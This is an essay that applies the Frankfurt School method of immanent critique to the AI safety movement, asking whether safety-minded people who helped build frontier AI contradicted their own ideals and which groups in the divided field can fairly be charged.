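# Judging AI safety by its own ideals: immanent critique and the movement's part in building frontier AI

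## What the charge says and where the method comes from

Immanent critique judges a practice by its own norms, which are either professed by its participants or implied by how they do things. The critic shows that following these norms leads people to violate them, so the norms themselves have to change. The method comes from nineteenth-century German philosophy, and its best-known users were the Frankfurt School, a group of Marxist social theorists around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders, charities and campaigners whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It is a natural target for the method because its members have written down their ideals at great length and some of them went on to build the technology they had warned about.

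### The charge

People and organisations that profess caution about advanced AI, and want its benefits to reach everyone, helped found, fund and staff the companies now racing to build it, often giving safety as their reason. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* gives an example from OpenAI, where he started work in 2021. Researchers there who cared about safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind of answers they prefer. Some safety-minded researchers also joined WebGPT, a project to let a language model browse the internet, on the argument that a model that could look things up would be more honest. By Ngo's account, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code and techniques from an RLHF project called InstructGPT, and someone on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus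 the Web". ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 drew many billions of dollars into the field.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, disputes the causal link. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. Ngo finds that hard to believe, but he does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he says he cannot reliably reason about consequences on that scale. He says some people tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, which he calls "pessimization", and he would not trust them with great power, or trust a community that fails to hold them to account. He singles out safety researchers because he thinks they take their effect on the world more seriously than any other group of similar size. He includes himself in the criticism, recalling that he voted down a post about the community's reluctance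 to criticise AI companies because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

Most people who press the charge do not use the Frankfurt School's vocabulary. Ngo writes of motivated reasoning and accountability, and others of hypocrisy or broken promises. The philosophers who explain the method usually apply it to something much larger than a young movement. *What is Immanent Critique?* (Stahl, 2013) introduces it as a critique of modern capitalist society, and the worked examples in *The Limits of Immanent Critique* (Fraser, 2023) include meritocracy and the labour market. The method therefore needs some adjusting to fit this case. It is worth adjusting because "they betrayed their ideals" can mean that people fell short of a good standard, or that the standard itself went wrong when people followed it, and the ordinary vocabulary does not distinguish the two.

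### From Hegel to Adorno

The method began as Hegel's answer to a problem he set out in the Introduction to the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). He wanted to examine whether various ways of knowing the world hold up. That requires a standard, but no standard has been justified at the outset. If the philosopher supplies one, the person whose knowledge she is testing need not accept it. Each side can then only assure the other that it is right, and "one arid assurance is just as valid as another". Hegel argued that consciousness provides its own standard. Anyone who claims to know a thing already distinguishes between the thing as it is and his knowledge of it, which gives him a measure for that knowledge, so the philosopher can put her own ideas aside and look on.

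Hegel's first case in the book is the belief that bare sensation gives us the richest knowledge there is. When someone who holds this belief tries to state one thing he knows in that way, he has only words such as "this", "here" and "now", which fit any object. By his own measure, he has told us almost nothing. Hegel goes beyond catching him out by arguing that his standard fails too. The standard was what this way of knowing counted as "the thing itself", so it fails along with the knowledge. The failure has a definite content, which shapes the view that comes next.

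Hegel was writing about knowledge, and Marx applied the procedure to politics in *Letters from the Deutsch-Französische Jahrbücher*. Marx wrote the relevant letter to Arnold Ruge in September 1843, and the two published it the following February in their journal's only issue. He complained that the reformers of the day had no exact idea of what the future ought to be, but he did not want to offer a ready-made system such as the utopia in Étienne Cabet's *Voyage en Icarie*. Instead, he wrote, "We develop new principles for the world out of the world's own principles."

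Marx's example was a dispute in Germany, where some people wanted a representative system of government to replace one based on social estates. Extreme socialists thought the dispute beneath them, but Marx advised the critic to take it up, because arguing for representation would interest a large party. The critic could then ask what representation is for. If its purpose is that human beings should rule rather than private property, a parliament alone is not enough and the party has to go beyond its own programme, which is why Marx said its victory is also its defeat.

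Stahl notes that Marx, in his early writings, also required criticism to explain the contradictions it finds. Marx called criticism that stops at finding them vulgar, and held that true criticism explains how a contradiction arose and why it had to. He looked for the explanation in domination. He thought a society's picture of itself usually comes from one group within it but passes for an impartial description, so the critic cannot take it at face value. Stahl thinks this approach left Marx able to conclude less than Hegel. Hegel could hold that a failed standard points towards its successor, whereas Marx could show only that a practice was inconsistent and would somehow have to give way. The demand for an explanation still seems right, and it applies to critics of the AI safety movement too. They need to show that the movement's caution helped to cause a product launch, which is much harder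 than showing that the launch conflicts with a founding charter.

The Institute for Social Research opened in 1923 as a centre for Marxist scholarship, and Max Horkheimer led it from 1930, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno*. In *Materialism and Morality*, Horkheimer (1933) replied to people who said that the bourgeois ideals of freedom, equality and justice had turned out to be poor ones. He blamed social conditions instead. Bourgeois society, he thought, rested on the ideal that private interest and the general interest would coincide, and they could do so only if the economic order changed. But he also argued that the ideals had taken their content from the free market and that this content now had to change, so that individual freedom required people to submit their economic independence to a plan. Few liberals of 1933 would have recognised this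 as their own ideal, so the passage is a warning about how much latitude the method gives a critic to decide what somebody else's ideal really means.

Theodor Adorno, Horkheimer's younger colleague, treated fair exchange in a similar way, most fully in *Negative Dialectics* (1966). Defenders of market society hold that people trade equal for equal and that nobody forces them to. Following Marx, Adorno replied that workers who sell their labour give more than they get back, so an exchange that is equal on paper conceals an unequal one. He wanted exchange to become as free and fair as its defenders said it already was, and he thought that if the ideal were abandoned, naked privilege and outright seizure would take its place.

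The tradition would not simply declare capitalism unjust, though that would be more direct, and Fraser, who ends up rejecting the method, explains why. Even if some principles of justice hold in every society, the critic still has to explain how she came to know them, and until she does, her confidence looks dogmatic. Deriving the principles from what reasonable people would agree to in some ideal situation does not help much, because choosing the right ideal situation already requires a view about justice. People who do not recognise a principle also will not treat a breach of it as a reason to act differently, and this tradition considers criticism that moves nobody politically useless.

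Adorno's own reasons for the method had more to do with the century he lived in. In *Prisms* (1955), he called a standpoint outside society fictitious. A critic who condemns a whole culture from above tends to rely on some notion of what is "natural", which is itself a commonplace of that culture. He had also seen the wholesale dismissal of ideas as mere ideology become a pretext for terror in the Soviet bloc. And a critic who applies ready-made labels never has to learn much about her subject, whereas Adorno asked the immanent critic to learn a great deal about it. He added a rule that bears on any accusation of hypocrisy. When the critic finds a failing, she should be slow to blame the individual's psychology and should first ask whether the task, as people had set it, was insoluble.

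He did not think the method was safe either. Somebody wholly absorbed in a practice cannot see where it is heading, so the critic has to take part and also stand back. The critic also needs ideals to hold people to. Adorno feared that the culture of his day was no longer presented as anything more than merchandise. Stahl (2019), in *Immanent Critique*, finds the same fear in Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the School's next generation, who wrote in 1976 that if the bourgeois ideals had been abandoned, an immanent critic had nothing left to appeal to. The AI safety movement does not present that difficulty, because its members still profess their ideals in public and in some detail.

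### The accused

The movement has no formal membership. It includes academics, non-profit staff, employees of AI companies, grant-makers and people who lobby or protest. They generally use "catastrophic risk" to mean harm on the scale of whole societies, up to human extinction. An engineer who makes driverless cars more reliable also works on AI safety in the everyday sense, but she need not share any of these concerns, and the charge does not apply to her.

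Many of the movement's people, and much of its outlook, came from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which also have interests besides AI. The rationalist community grew up in the late 2000s around blogs about how to reason better, chiefly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Yudkowsky had argued for years that a machine far smarter than its makers might well destroy them, and he had co-founded a research institute, now called MIRI, to work on the problem. Effective altruism took shape around 2010, and Oxford philosophers were prominent among its founders. Its adherents ask how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. Many of them still favor malaria nets or farm animal welfare. Others came to think that even a small reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs almost anything else a donor could fund, and they made AI their top priority.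 Both communities overlap heavily with AI safety, but many safety researchers would not call themselves rationalists or effective altruists.

Ngo thinks effective altruism changed how the field justified its work. By his account, MIRI's researchers looked for problems they could not have solved even in a much simplified setting, and worried less about how each result would affect the balance between safety and danger. As effective-altruist thinking spread, researchers increasingly defended their projects by the consequences they expected. Ngo believes this made self-deception easier, because the future could go in so many ways that almost anyone can find one in which their own project helps. His claim concerns a habit of justification shared by a whole community, which makes it closer to what Adorno had in mind than a complaint about a few ambitious individuals would be.

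A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Ngo traces the history of three such companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Though called labs, they are businesses that sell products to the public. A company that stops improving its models can lose its place at the frontier as others advance, so each has a reason to keep building stronger ones, whatever its founders feel about the pace.

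People in the movement divide technical work into alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and capabilities research, which makes the systems able to do more. The division matters because the community's plan, in Ngo's summary, was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. If that succeeds, developers will know how to control very powerful systems by the time they build them. Alignment work that raises capabilities just as much helps prepare for the danger but also brings it nearer.

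RLHF is hard to classify under this division. A language model that has only learned to continue text often ignores instructions or wanders off the subject. After RLHF it mostly does what the user asks, which is alignment on the plainest reading of the definition and also makes the model worth paying for. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A safety researcher could see this as good news about obedience, while a product manager could see it as a way to get more out of a much smaller model.

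Ngo concludes that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning, and that no widely held definition now picks out a kind of alignment research that is robustly good for the world. RLHF alone does not support so broad a conclusion, because other techniques may not serve both purposes as it did. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, for instance, might add little to what the model can do. The case does suggest, more narrowly, that a sincere researcher could have applied the rule "alignment faster than capabilities" to each of her projects, judged each time that she was keeping to it, and still have sped up what she feared.

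## Choosing between external, internal and immanent critique

A researcher who keeps to her own rule and still speeds up what she feared has not obviously broken a promise, so anyone who thinks she went wrong has to say by what standard. An external critic uses a standard that the people she criticises need not accept. An internal critic uses one that they accept and could meet, and argues that they have failed to meet it. An immanent critic also starts from a standard they accept, but argues that following it leads people to violate it, so both the standard and the conduct have to change. Each kind of critique needs different evidence and supports a different remedy. A critic who has not decided which argument she is making can easily show that people broke a promise and then treat that as proof that the whole ideal was flawed.

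### What each critic has to prove

Fraser distinguishes internal from immanent critique with the example of meritocracy, the ideal that talent and work should decide how people do in life. Suppose a society professes this ideal, but the children of the rich still get the best jobs. The internal critic says the society fails to reward talent. She thinks this failing can be corrected, and might recommend better schools or fairer hiring.

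The immanent critic looks at what happens when people do reward talent. Meritocrats think inequality is just when talent produces it, so they let the talented become much richer than everyone else. The talented pass their advantages on to their children, and eventually inherited advantage counts for more than talent, which is what meritocrats set out to prevent. Fairer hiring will not help for long, because the winners of every fair competition grow rich enough to make the next one unfair.

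Fraser offers this as an illustration and does not vouch for it. One could object that a heavy inheritance tax would let a society keep the ideal and meet it. If that worked, the immanent critic would have found an internal failing instead. So the critic has to show that adopting the norm caused the violations and that no available adjustment would prevent them. Fraser calls such a norm "structurally self-undermining".

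Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in the Frankfurt School tradition, adds that the norm must help to make the practice what it is. Trying to checkmate the opponent is such a norm in chess, but politeness isn't, so we would learn little about chess from a contradiction in players' manners.

An internal critic has less to prove. She needs evidence that people accepted a standard, fell short of it, and could have done better. Stahl gives the example of officials who see themselves as protectors of human rights everywhere, while their country's foreign policy disregards those rights. To call the officials hypocrites, she must also show that they knew they were falling short. *Some Varieties of Normative Social Critique*, following a classification by the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, separates people who know they are falling short from people who do not. Those who do not know mainly need to hear the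 facts, and may well respond by trying to do better. The distinction is not always clear. In *An American Dilemma*, the Swedish social scientist Gunnar Myrdal criticised white Americans for betraying their own basic values, and they could escape outright hypocrisy only by telling themselves stories about race.

Stahl thinks internal critique is rather weak. If people do evil but their deeds match their words, an internal critic has no grounds to object. When words and deeds do conflict, pointing this out does not settle which should change.

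An external critic avoids both problems because her standard does not depend on what anyone professes, but she has to defend that standard. In *Practical Understanding, Rationality, and Social Critique*, Schafer (2022) defends this kind of criticism as legitimate because sometimes the most important thing to say about a practice is that it offends against something of great objective importance, whether or not the participants agree. He shares the Frankfurt School's worry that such a critic may look dogmatic and persuade nobody. He describes purely external criticism as reasoning about people, whereas the immanent critic tries to reason with them.

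### Where the critic finds the norm

Both the internal and the immanent critic need a norm that really belongs to the people they criticise. Michael Walzer, the American political philosopher, thought critics could find such norms by staying "connected" to a community. As Stahl presents him, Walzer saw social criticism as a continuation of the complaints that people who share a moral outlook make to one another. The critic interprets what the community already believes rather than inventing a theory of justice. She can still challenge powerful people this way, because they justify their position with ideals that make it look better than it is, and she can turn those ideals against them.

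The usual objection is that a critic who may use only existing norms can repair a society but never transform it. Fraser illustrates this with two eighteenth-century feminists who both demanded that women be educated. Mary Wollstonecraft argued that education makes women better wives and more sensible mothers, which her readers already wanted. Olympe de Gouges argued that women are men's equals and should be educated for that reason. Fraser reads this as a demand that society adopt a new standard, which a critic restricted to existing norms could not have made.

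The example is less clear-cut than it looks. De Gouges modelled her declaration of 1791 on the French revolutionaries' Declaration of the Rights of Man, so one could say she was holding them to their own principles. Whether a demand repairs or transforms seems to depend partly on how generously the critic reads the norm she starts from.

Stahl still presses the objection against Walzer, arguing that critics who must stay connected to a shared framework cannot aim at radical change and can only bring it about by accident. He adds that few modern societies have a single moral framework that everyone accepts. People also disagree about what the accepted framework says, and Walzer tends to favour the dominant interpretation.

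In *Critique of Forms of Life*, Jaeggi replies that an immanent critic starts from existing norms but does not have to end with them. She thinks a form of life, by which she means a bundle of social practices through which people try to solve problems, can fail by its own standards. When it does, the critic works out why the norm keeps defeating itself, and that understanding leads to a better norm, perhaps one nobody held before. Susen (2022), in *Between forms of life and immanent criticism*, stresses that for Jaeggi, as for Hegel, the critic tests norm and reality against each other and so has no earlier harmony between them to restore.

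This answers the charge of conservatism, but it has a drawback. Fraser points out that Jaeggi leaves the step from a broken norm to a better one underspecified, and doubts that anyone can specify it fully. In the case of meritocracy, someone who accepts the diagnosis might conclude that society should confiscate large inheritances, or that talent does not justify large rewards in the first place. Recognizing the contradiction is not enough to decide between these conclusions.

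Susen has a related worry about judging forms of life by whether they solve their problems. Supporters of a dictatorship may say that it solves its problems very well. Susen thinks that deciding what counts as success requires values that problem-solving does not supply.

Stahl adds a distinction between two ways of finding a norm. In the first, which is Walzer's, the critic interprets the ideals people openly accept and draws out implications they had not noticed. But any set of ideals allows several interpretations. The philosopher Charles Taylor proposed ways to choose among them, such as preferring the interpretation that deals best with objections. Stahl replies that a community might care more about being faithful to its ancestors' intentions, and the critic would need a further argument to show that it should not.

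The alternative, which Stahl prefers, is to reconstruct norms from practice. On his account, a community has a norm when each member treats the others as entitled to criticise her for breaking it. The norm may be unstated, and it may contradict the norms that members do state. He imagines a community that sincerely professes equality between the sexes, but where nobody objects when men treat women badly and some people approve. Its norm in practice is discrimination. A norm that a critic reconstructs from practice may therefore be worse than the official one. Stahl accepts this, but thinks the members have only a very weak reason to endorse such a norm, and that moral reasons easily outweigh it.

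A critic of the AI safety movement can use both approaches. She can interpret its charters, essays and policies, and she can observe what its members reproach one another for. Ngo's downvote, which he cast for fear of alienating OpenAI, is a small piece of evidence of the second kind. One vote cannot establish a norm, but if many others did the same, the community had a working norm against annoying the labs, whatever it professed about accountability.

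### One complaint in three forms

Take the complaint that people who call advanced AI extremely dangerous are running companies that build it.

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, makes an external critique in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She attacks longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's very long future is a moral priority, or even the overriding one. Longtermism gives some effective altruists a reason to prioritize preventing extinction. They argue that every additional person with a good enough life makes the world better, and that trillions might live if humanity survives. The value of those lives can seem to outweigh enormous suffering today.

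Crary rejects both the arithmetic and the standpoint behind it. Longtermists assume that they can measure wellbeing from no particular point of view and compare it across continents and centuries. She thinks anyone who looks at the world this way will miss injustice, because understanding what racism or colonial dispossession has done to people requires knowing the history. She reports that effective altruists reply that nothing in principle stops them from evaluating social movements and using evidence from sociology or political theory. She answers that their detached method keeps them from seeing what the movements are protesting about. That seems hasty, since a donor can read the history before doing the calculations. But Crary is right that reading it will not help much if the calculations then outweigh everything the donor learned.

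Her other objection is that rich foundations, including longtermist ones, decide what counts as good and shape public life with hardly any public accountability, and that tax exemptions help them do it. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, extends this objection to AI companies. She says that the companies' idea of "AI safety" covers only the theoretical danger of a rogue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level intelligence in all or most domains. It leaves out biased algorithms, exploited workers, lost privacy and heavy energy use. She argues that longtermism then allows company leaders to present building AGI as philanthropy that matters more than these harms.

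Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres have similarly argued that the language of safety and of benefiting humanity helps the people building AGI evade accountability for harm to marginalised groups.

If these critics are right, a company that kept all its safety commitments would still be at fault, since it committed itself to the wrong things and nobody gave it the authority to decide for everyone. But because their critique doesn't rest on the movement's own ideals, a longtermist who is happy to add up future lives can hear Crary out and find nothing in his own outlook that obliges him to agree. Her attack on longtermism also doesn't cover researchers who fear AI for the sake of people alive today and have no opinion about trillions of descendants, though the complaint about unaccountable power still applies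 to them.

It can be hard to say who counts as an outsider. Peter Singer's utilitarian ethics inspired effective altruism, but he criticises longtermists. He doubts that humanity is at a unique turning point and thinks that helping people out of poverty is as likely to improve the future as almost anything else. He belongs to effective altruism but not to longtermism, so whether his criticism is internal depends on whom he is addressing. Krüger, in *Symposium zu Rahel Jaeggi*, attributes to Jaeggi the more general view that inside and outside are hard to separate in practice in societies like ours. Schafer goes further and treats the kinds of critique as regions of a spectrum.

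An internal critique judges an organization by a promise it made. Suppose a company promises to finish a set of safety tests before it releases any new model, and then releases one with the tests half done. The critic can think the company's ideals are excellent. She has to show that the company made the promise, that it was still in force on the day of the release, and that the company could have kept it. Her remedy is for the company to finish its tests next time.

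If the company skipped the tests it had promised because a rival was about to release a similar model, the critic has to ask whether any company in that position could have waited and stayed at the frontier. If it could have waited a month without losing much, it simply broke its promise. If no frontier company could ever have waited without falling behind, the fault may lie in the plan of being careful at the frontier, and the argument starts to become immanent.

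A full immanent critique starts from the ideal that, if somebody is going to build very powerful AI, careful people should build it first. Careful people who accept this ideal start a lab. To be first they need the strongest models, which are expensive, so they raise investment and sell products. Their success shows everyone else what is possible. It also alarms other careful people, who are not sure that the first group is careful enough and who, by the same ideal, should start their own lab. Each lab now has less time for caution than it would have had alone, so following an ideal meant to ensure that powerful AI is built carefully has made everyone building it less careful.

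The argument doesn't depend on anyone lying or breaking a promise. It is stronger if the founders are all sincere, because insincere founders would only show that people had failed to follow the ideal.

Crary's short history of the companies fits the pattern. OpenAI's founders championed AGI for all humanity, Anthropic's founders then looked for a better approach, and Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, later started xAI "to build a good AGI". But the sequence alone proves little, because founders who mainly wanted money or fame would have had reason to say the same things, and companies with no interest in safety might have raced just as hard. The critic needs evidence that the ideal moved people to act, and that the race would have been slower or less dangerous without those people. She also has to show that a loose movement can hold an ideal at all, which Fraser's argument about groups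 makes difficult.

Even then, she would not know what to replace the ideal with. Two possibilities are "careful people should build only if others have agreed to stop" and "nobody should build."

### How each form goes wrong

External critique goes wrong when the critic takes her own standard for granted and mistakes the other side's indifference to it for guilt. She can at least say where that standard comes from.

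Internal critics often misjudge what counts as a promise. Companies publish hopes, forecasts and statements of intent as well as commitments, and a critic who treats them all as commitments will see broken promises where none were made. Even a sound internal criticism can make matters worse. The company in the example could respond by withdrawing its promise to finish the tests. Its actions would then match its stated commitments, so the internal critic would have no remaining objection, but anyone worried about untested models would have more reason to worry.

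Critics who use immanent critique are prone to two mistakes. They may describe an ordinary failure as inevitable because that sounds more profound. They may also read their own values into the ideal they are examining and then conclude that the ideal has been violated. The second mistake is worse because it is harder to spot.

A critic can easily read her own ideals into a phrase like "benefit for all humanity". She might argue that a technology can benefit everyone only if everyone has a say in it, and that a private company contradicts its own ideal by controlling the technology itself. But she has supplied the premise that everyone must have a say. The company may have meant that everyone would be healthier and richer, which a benevolent monarch could also bring about. There is a good case for democratic control of powerful technology, but the critic should either make it openly, as an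 outsider, or find a commitment to shared control in what the company has said or in how its members hold one another to account. If she does neither, the company can fairly answer that it never promised shared control, and that answer will probably discredit whatever else she got right.

A useful check is to state the norm without mentioning the verdict and ask whether the people accused would have agreed to it beforehand, though they may refuse for bad reasons. Jaeggi allows the critic to finish with a norm they would have rejected, as long as she doesn't start with one.

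Crary comes close to this line herself. Most of her article is openly external critique, but her claim that longtermism "hastens the sorts of hazards it is supposed to head off" is immanent. That claim succeeds only if the hazards are the ones longtermists are trying to prevent, and they rank AI and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of extinction. Much of what Crary describes is instead the suffering that climate change and unjust institutions cause now. Longtermists would agree that this suffering is terrible but deny that it is the hazard they meant.

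Crary does have the material for a better argument. Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, thinks environmental damage is unlikely to end humanity directly but could cause political instability that leads to some other catastrophe. Crary asks why, in that case, he does not treat it as more urgent, which judges Ord by his own standard. To prove that longtermism defeats itself, she would also have to show that longtermists' priorities have made the environment worse, or politics less stable, than they would otherwise have been.

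## Deciding who can be charged

Crary could hold Toby Ord to his own standard because Ord is one person, and we expect a person to hold consistent beliefs. The AI safety movement, however, is made up of many people who disagree. Its defenders can object that some members warned about advanced AI while others built it, and that a field does not contradict itself just because its members differ. This heterogeneity objection defeats only some versions of the charge, depending on which people or groups the critic accuses.

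### A contradiction that nobody holds

Fraser supports the objection philosophically by asking what is wrong with a self-undermining norm. She imagines John, who adopts a rule for revising his beliefs in light of evidence. The rule makes him so nervous that he can no longer follow it. John is irrational because he is trying to follow the rule while making himself unable to. But this diagnosis depends on John having aims, and Fraser doubts that a whole society has any.

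An immanent critic might answer that a society "aims" at whatever it normally produces. Fraser replies that a car engine normally produces heat and has a cooling system to reduce it, but nobody thinks this makes the engine incoherent. If "aim" means only "normal product", working against an aim is no longer a fault.

She then compares two cases from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In one, a panel of three experts advises a government on global warming. The panel votes on whether carbon emissions exceed a certain level, whether emissions above that level would raise the temperature by at least 1.5 °C over the next three decades, and whether the temperature will rise by that much. One expert accepts all three claims. Another accepts the claim about emissions but rejects the other two. The last accepts that such emissions would cause the warming but rejects the other two claims.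 Each expert is consistent, but two of the three accept the claim about emissions, two accept the conditional, and two reject the prediction that follows from them. If the panel believes whatever most of its members believe, its beliefs are inconsistent, and Fraser thinks they ought not to be.

In the other case, a pollster asks ordinary members of the public about the same claims and finds the same inconsistency among the majority views. Fraser sees nothing wrong here as long as each respondent is consistent. The respondents have no common project, whereas the experts share the substantial project of advising the government, and each intends to play a part in it. Fraser concludes that demands of coherence apply only to agents, which include some groups but probably not whole societies.

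She relies on intuitions about two examples and admits she has no conclusive argument against treating complex social systems as agents. But the intuition about the poll is hard to give up. If someone told the respondents that the majority's views were inconsistent, it would be unclear what any of them should do about it.

The same pattern could arise in AI safety. The table is an illustration, with invented answers for three camps.

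| | This technology may be catastrophic | If so, our people should not build it | Our people should not build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners for a pause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety staff at labs | Yes | No | No |
| Researchers who doubt catastrophe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority, if the camps are equal in size | Yes | Yes | No |

The safety staff think the danger is a reason for careful people to work at the labs. The doubters agree that nobody should build a catastrophic technology, but they don't think AI is catastrophic. A critic who looks only at the bottom row would conclude that people in the movement fear the technology, think they should not build what they fear, and don't object when they do, but nobody in the table holds all three views.

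The majority is inconsistent whenever each of the three camps has less than half the members, even if the camps differ in size. If one camp has more than half, its consistent answers win every vote. So the critic can infer from an inconsistent majority of this kind that no camp has more than half the members, but she could have learned that by counting them.

The result also depends on whom she counts. People who doubt that AI could be catastrophic fit awkwardly into a movement whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk. If she leaves them out, everyone who remains accepts the first proposition, the larger of the two remaining camps decides the other propositions, and the inconsistency disappears.

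### How divided the field is

Surveys of the movement suggest that its members agree more about the danger than about what to do about it. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security and let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34% because some gave much higher figures.

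The person who ran the survey thought its main lesson was that leaders hold "a wide range of views", but the survey probably understates the division. A commenter on the survey listed MIRI and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, as groups outside the circle around effective altruism and its shared offices. If the summit drew mostly on that circle, it missed many of the people most likely to answer yes to all three propositions in the table.

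Informal polls have measured views on conduct more directly. About thirty people voted in *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* on LessWrong. Overall they preferred a global pause, now or soon, but almost none wanted a unilateral pause. They also agreed fairly strongly that it is acceptable to work in safety at a lab, even a less safe one. In the Effective Altruism Forum's version, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, from August 2025, the median voter probably also accepted safety work at labs. Voters who accepted lab jobs split about evenly on whether the work could be in capabilities. About 26% thought it wrong to invest in AI, and about 7% thought it wrong even to use it.

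In the LessWrong poll, people who want AI development to stop seem happy for their friends to join the companies developing it. Those views are compatible if they want every lab to stop but think that one lab stopping alone would achieve little. The organiser of the Effective Altruism Forum polls noticed another reason for caution. The policy questions were about what would be best, while the questions about personal conduct were about what was permissible, and an action can be permissible without being best. Both polls had few voters, all self-selected, so neither shows how common any of these views is.

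The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sees a sharper split. He thinks people who consider themselves part of the AI safety community have increasingly divided into two camps over whether to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him and concludes that most of effective altruism has joined the camp that wants to race "safely". The poster then narrows this to the claim that "the vast majority of money, power and influence" is on that side.

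The narrower claim could be true even if most effective altruists would vote for a pause. Donors and executives are few, so their views barely affect a survey that counts everyone equally. A critic who says that the movement backs the race should therefore specify whether she means its members' views or how its money is used. If she means the money, her argument is stronger against the people who control it than against the rest of the movement.

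Outside the movement, experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous in this way at all. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of the experts did not know specific concepts from AI safety, so agreeing with that statement does not make someone a member of the movement, and a critic can't treat it as a promise to be careful.

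AI safety is also divided from AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as biased algorithms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors by keywords and looked at who wrote with whom. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%.

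These figures may exaggerate the gap. By the same keyword test, 51% of authors with at least two papers in the collection had written on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left out authors who wrote on both or assigned each of them to one side, because their percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole network fit a network with only two kinds of author. Co-authorship also shows who works together, which is only a rough guide to who agrees.

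Still, the study helps to show who should not be charged. Many ethics researchers think that worrying about extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. They never accepted the ideal that careful people should build powerful AI first, so critics should not count their warnings about AI companies as part of the movement's professed caution.

### Which groups can contradict themselves

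A divided group can still be an agent. We hold companies and governments to their word even though their members often disagree. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency. The group needs purposes that it can pursue flexibly. Its members must acquiesce in this and authorise a voice to speak for the group. They must also construct that voice, which includes dealing with conflicts like the one on the expert panel. Finally, the group must be able to commit itself, so that others can hold it to what its voice has said.

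A frontier lab has all five. It pursues product and research goals and changes its plans when circumstances change. Employees who doubt that a launch is wise mostly go along with it or resign. Executives speak for the company, and its board and managers settle disputes about what it will do. The company also signs contracts and publishes policies that outsiders can check.

Suppose a lab's directors voted on the three propositions in the table and produced the inconsistent majority. Unlike poll respondents, they would have to resolve the inconsistency. They could let the first two votes settle the third, and stop building even though most of them opposed stopping. Or they could keep building and give up one of the other two claims. Either way, the board would have a position that a critic could test. If the board said that its technology might be catastrophic and that nobody in its position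 should build such a thing, but kept building, the critic could accuse the company of incoherence without first showing that any single director was incoherent.

Her case would still face a difficulty, because Fraser allows that an agent may impair one of its aims for the sake of another. A lab that accepts some extra risk to earn more revenue may be reckless or greedy, but it is not necessarily incoherent. To make the immanent charge, the critic has to show that the lab built powerful AI to make it safer, and that building it had the opposite effect. Individual employees' views don't establish the lab's aim, so a safety researcher's blog post saying that nobody should race does not commit her employer to staying out of the race.

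A grant-making foundation usually qualifies as a group agent too, because it has a board, a strategy and a budget it can commit. But donors often hedge, and a foundation that funds both safety work at a lab and a campaign to slow the labs down may be unsure which will help. So the critic needs to find what the foundation was trying to achieve and show that its grants hindered it. Some funds let several advisers each direct a share of the money, with nobody responsible for reconciling their choices. Such a fund is less of an agent, so it makes more sense to question each adviser about the grants she chose.

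Forum communities such as the one around LessWrong mostly fail the test. The company or charity that runs the site may be a group agent, and one could fairly criticise it for how it moderates. The users share interests and a vocabulary, but they have not authorised anyone to speak for them. Their votes rank posts, but nobody has the job of making the popular posts consistent with each other.

A forum can still have norms in Stahl's sense, because its members can hold one another to a rule without a spokesman or a common plan. A critic who found enough downvotes like Ngo's could say that the community discouraged criticism of the labs and that this was bad. But she could say that the forum had contradicted itself only if the users who discouraged criticism also praised accountability.

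The whole field is further from being an agent. Its members include campaigners who want to stop the labs and employees the labs would need in order to keep operating, and no one can commit them all to anything. Smaller groups within the field can become agents for a time, such as when several organisations agree on a joint campaign, and they are answerable for what they agreed. Fraser warns that people are quick to see agency where there isn't any, and the phrase "AI safety believes" encourages this.

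### Blame without a group agent

Fraser also offers an example that a critic of the field can use, in which many people enjoy climbing a remote mountain. The climbers seldom meet and hardly coordinate, so as a group they are not an agent. Together they wear away the paths, though no one climber makes a noticeable difference. Fraser says the climbers are collectively responsible for the erosion, although no individual is.

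Suppose many safety researchers took jobs at labs, and each made little difference but together they helped the labs move much faster. The heterogeneity objection would not clear them, because the critic would be blaming them for damage, which she would still have to prove, rather than for inconsistency.

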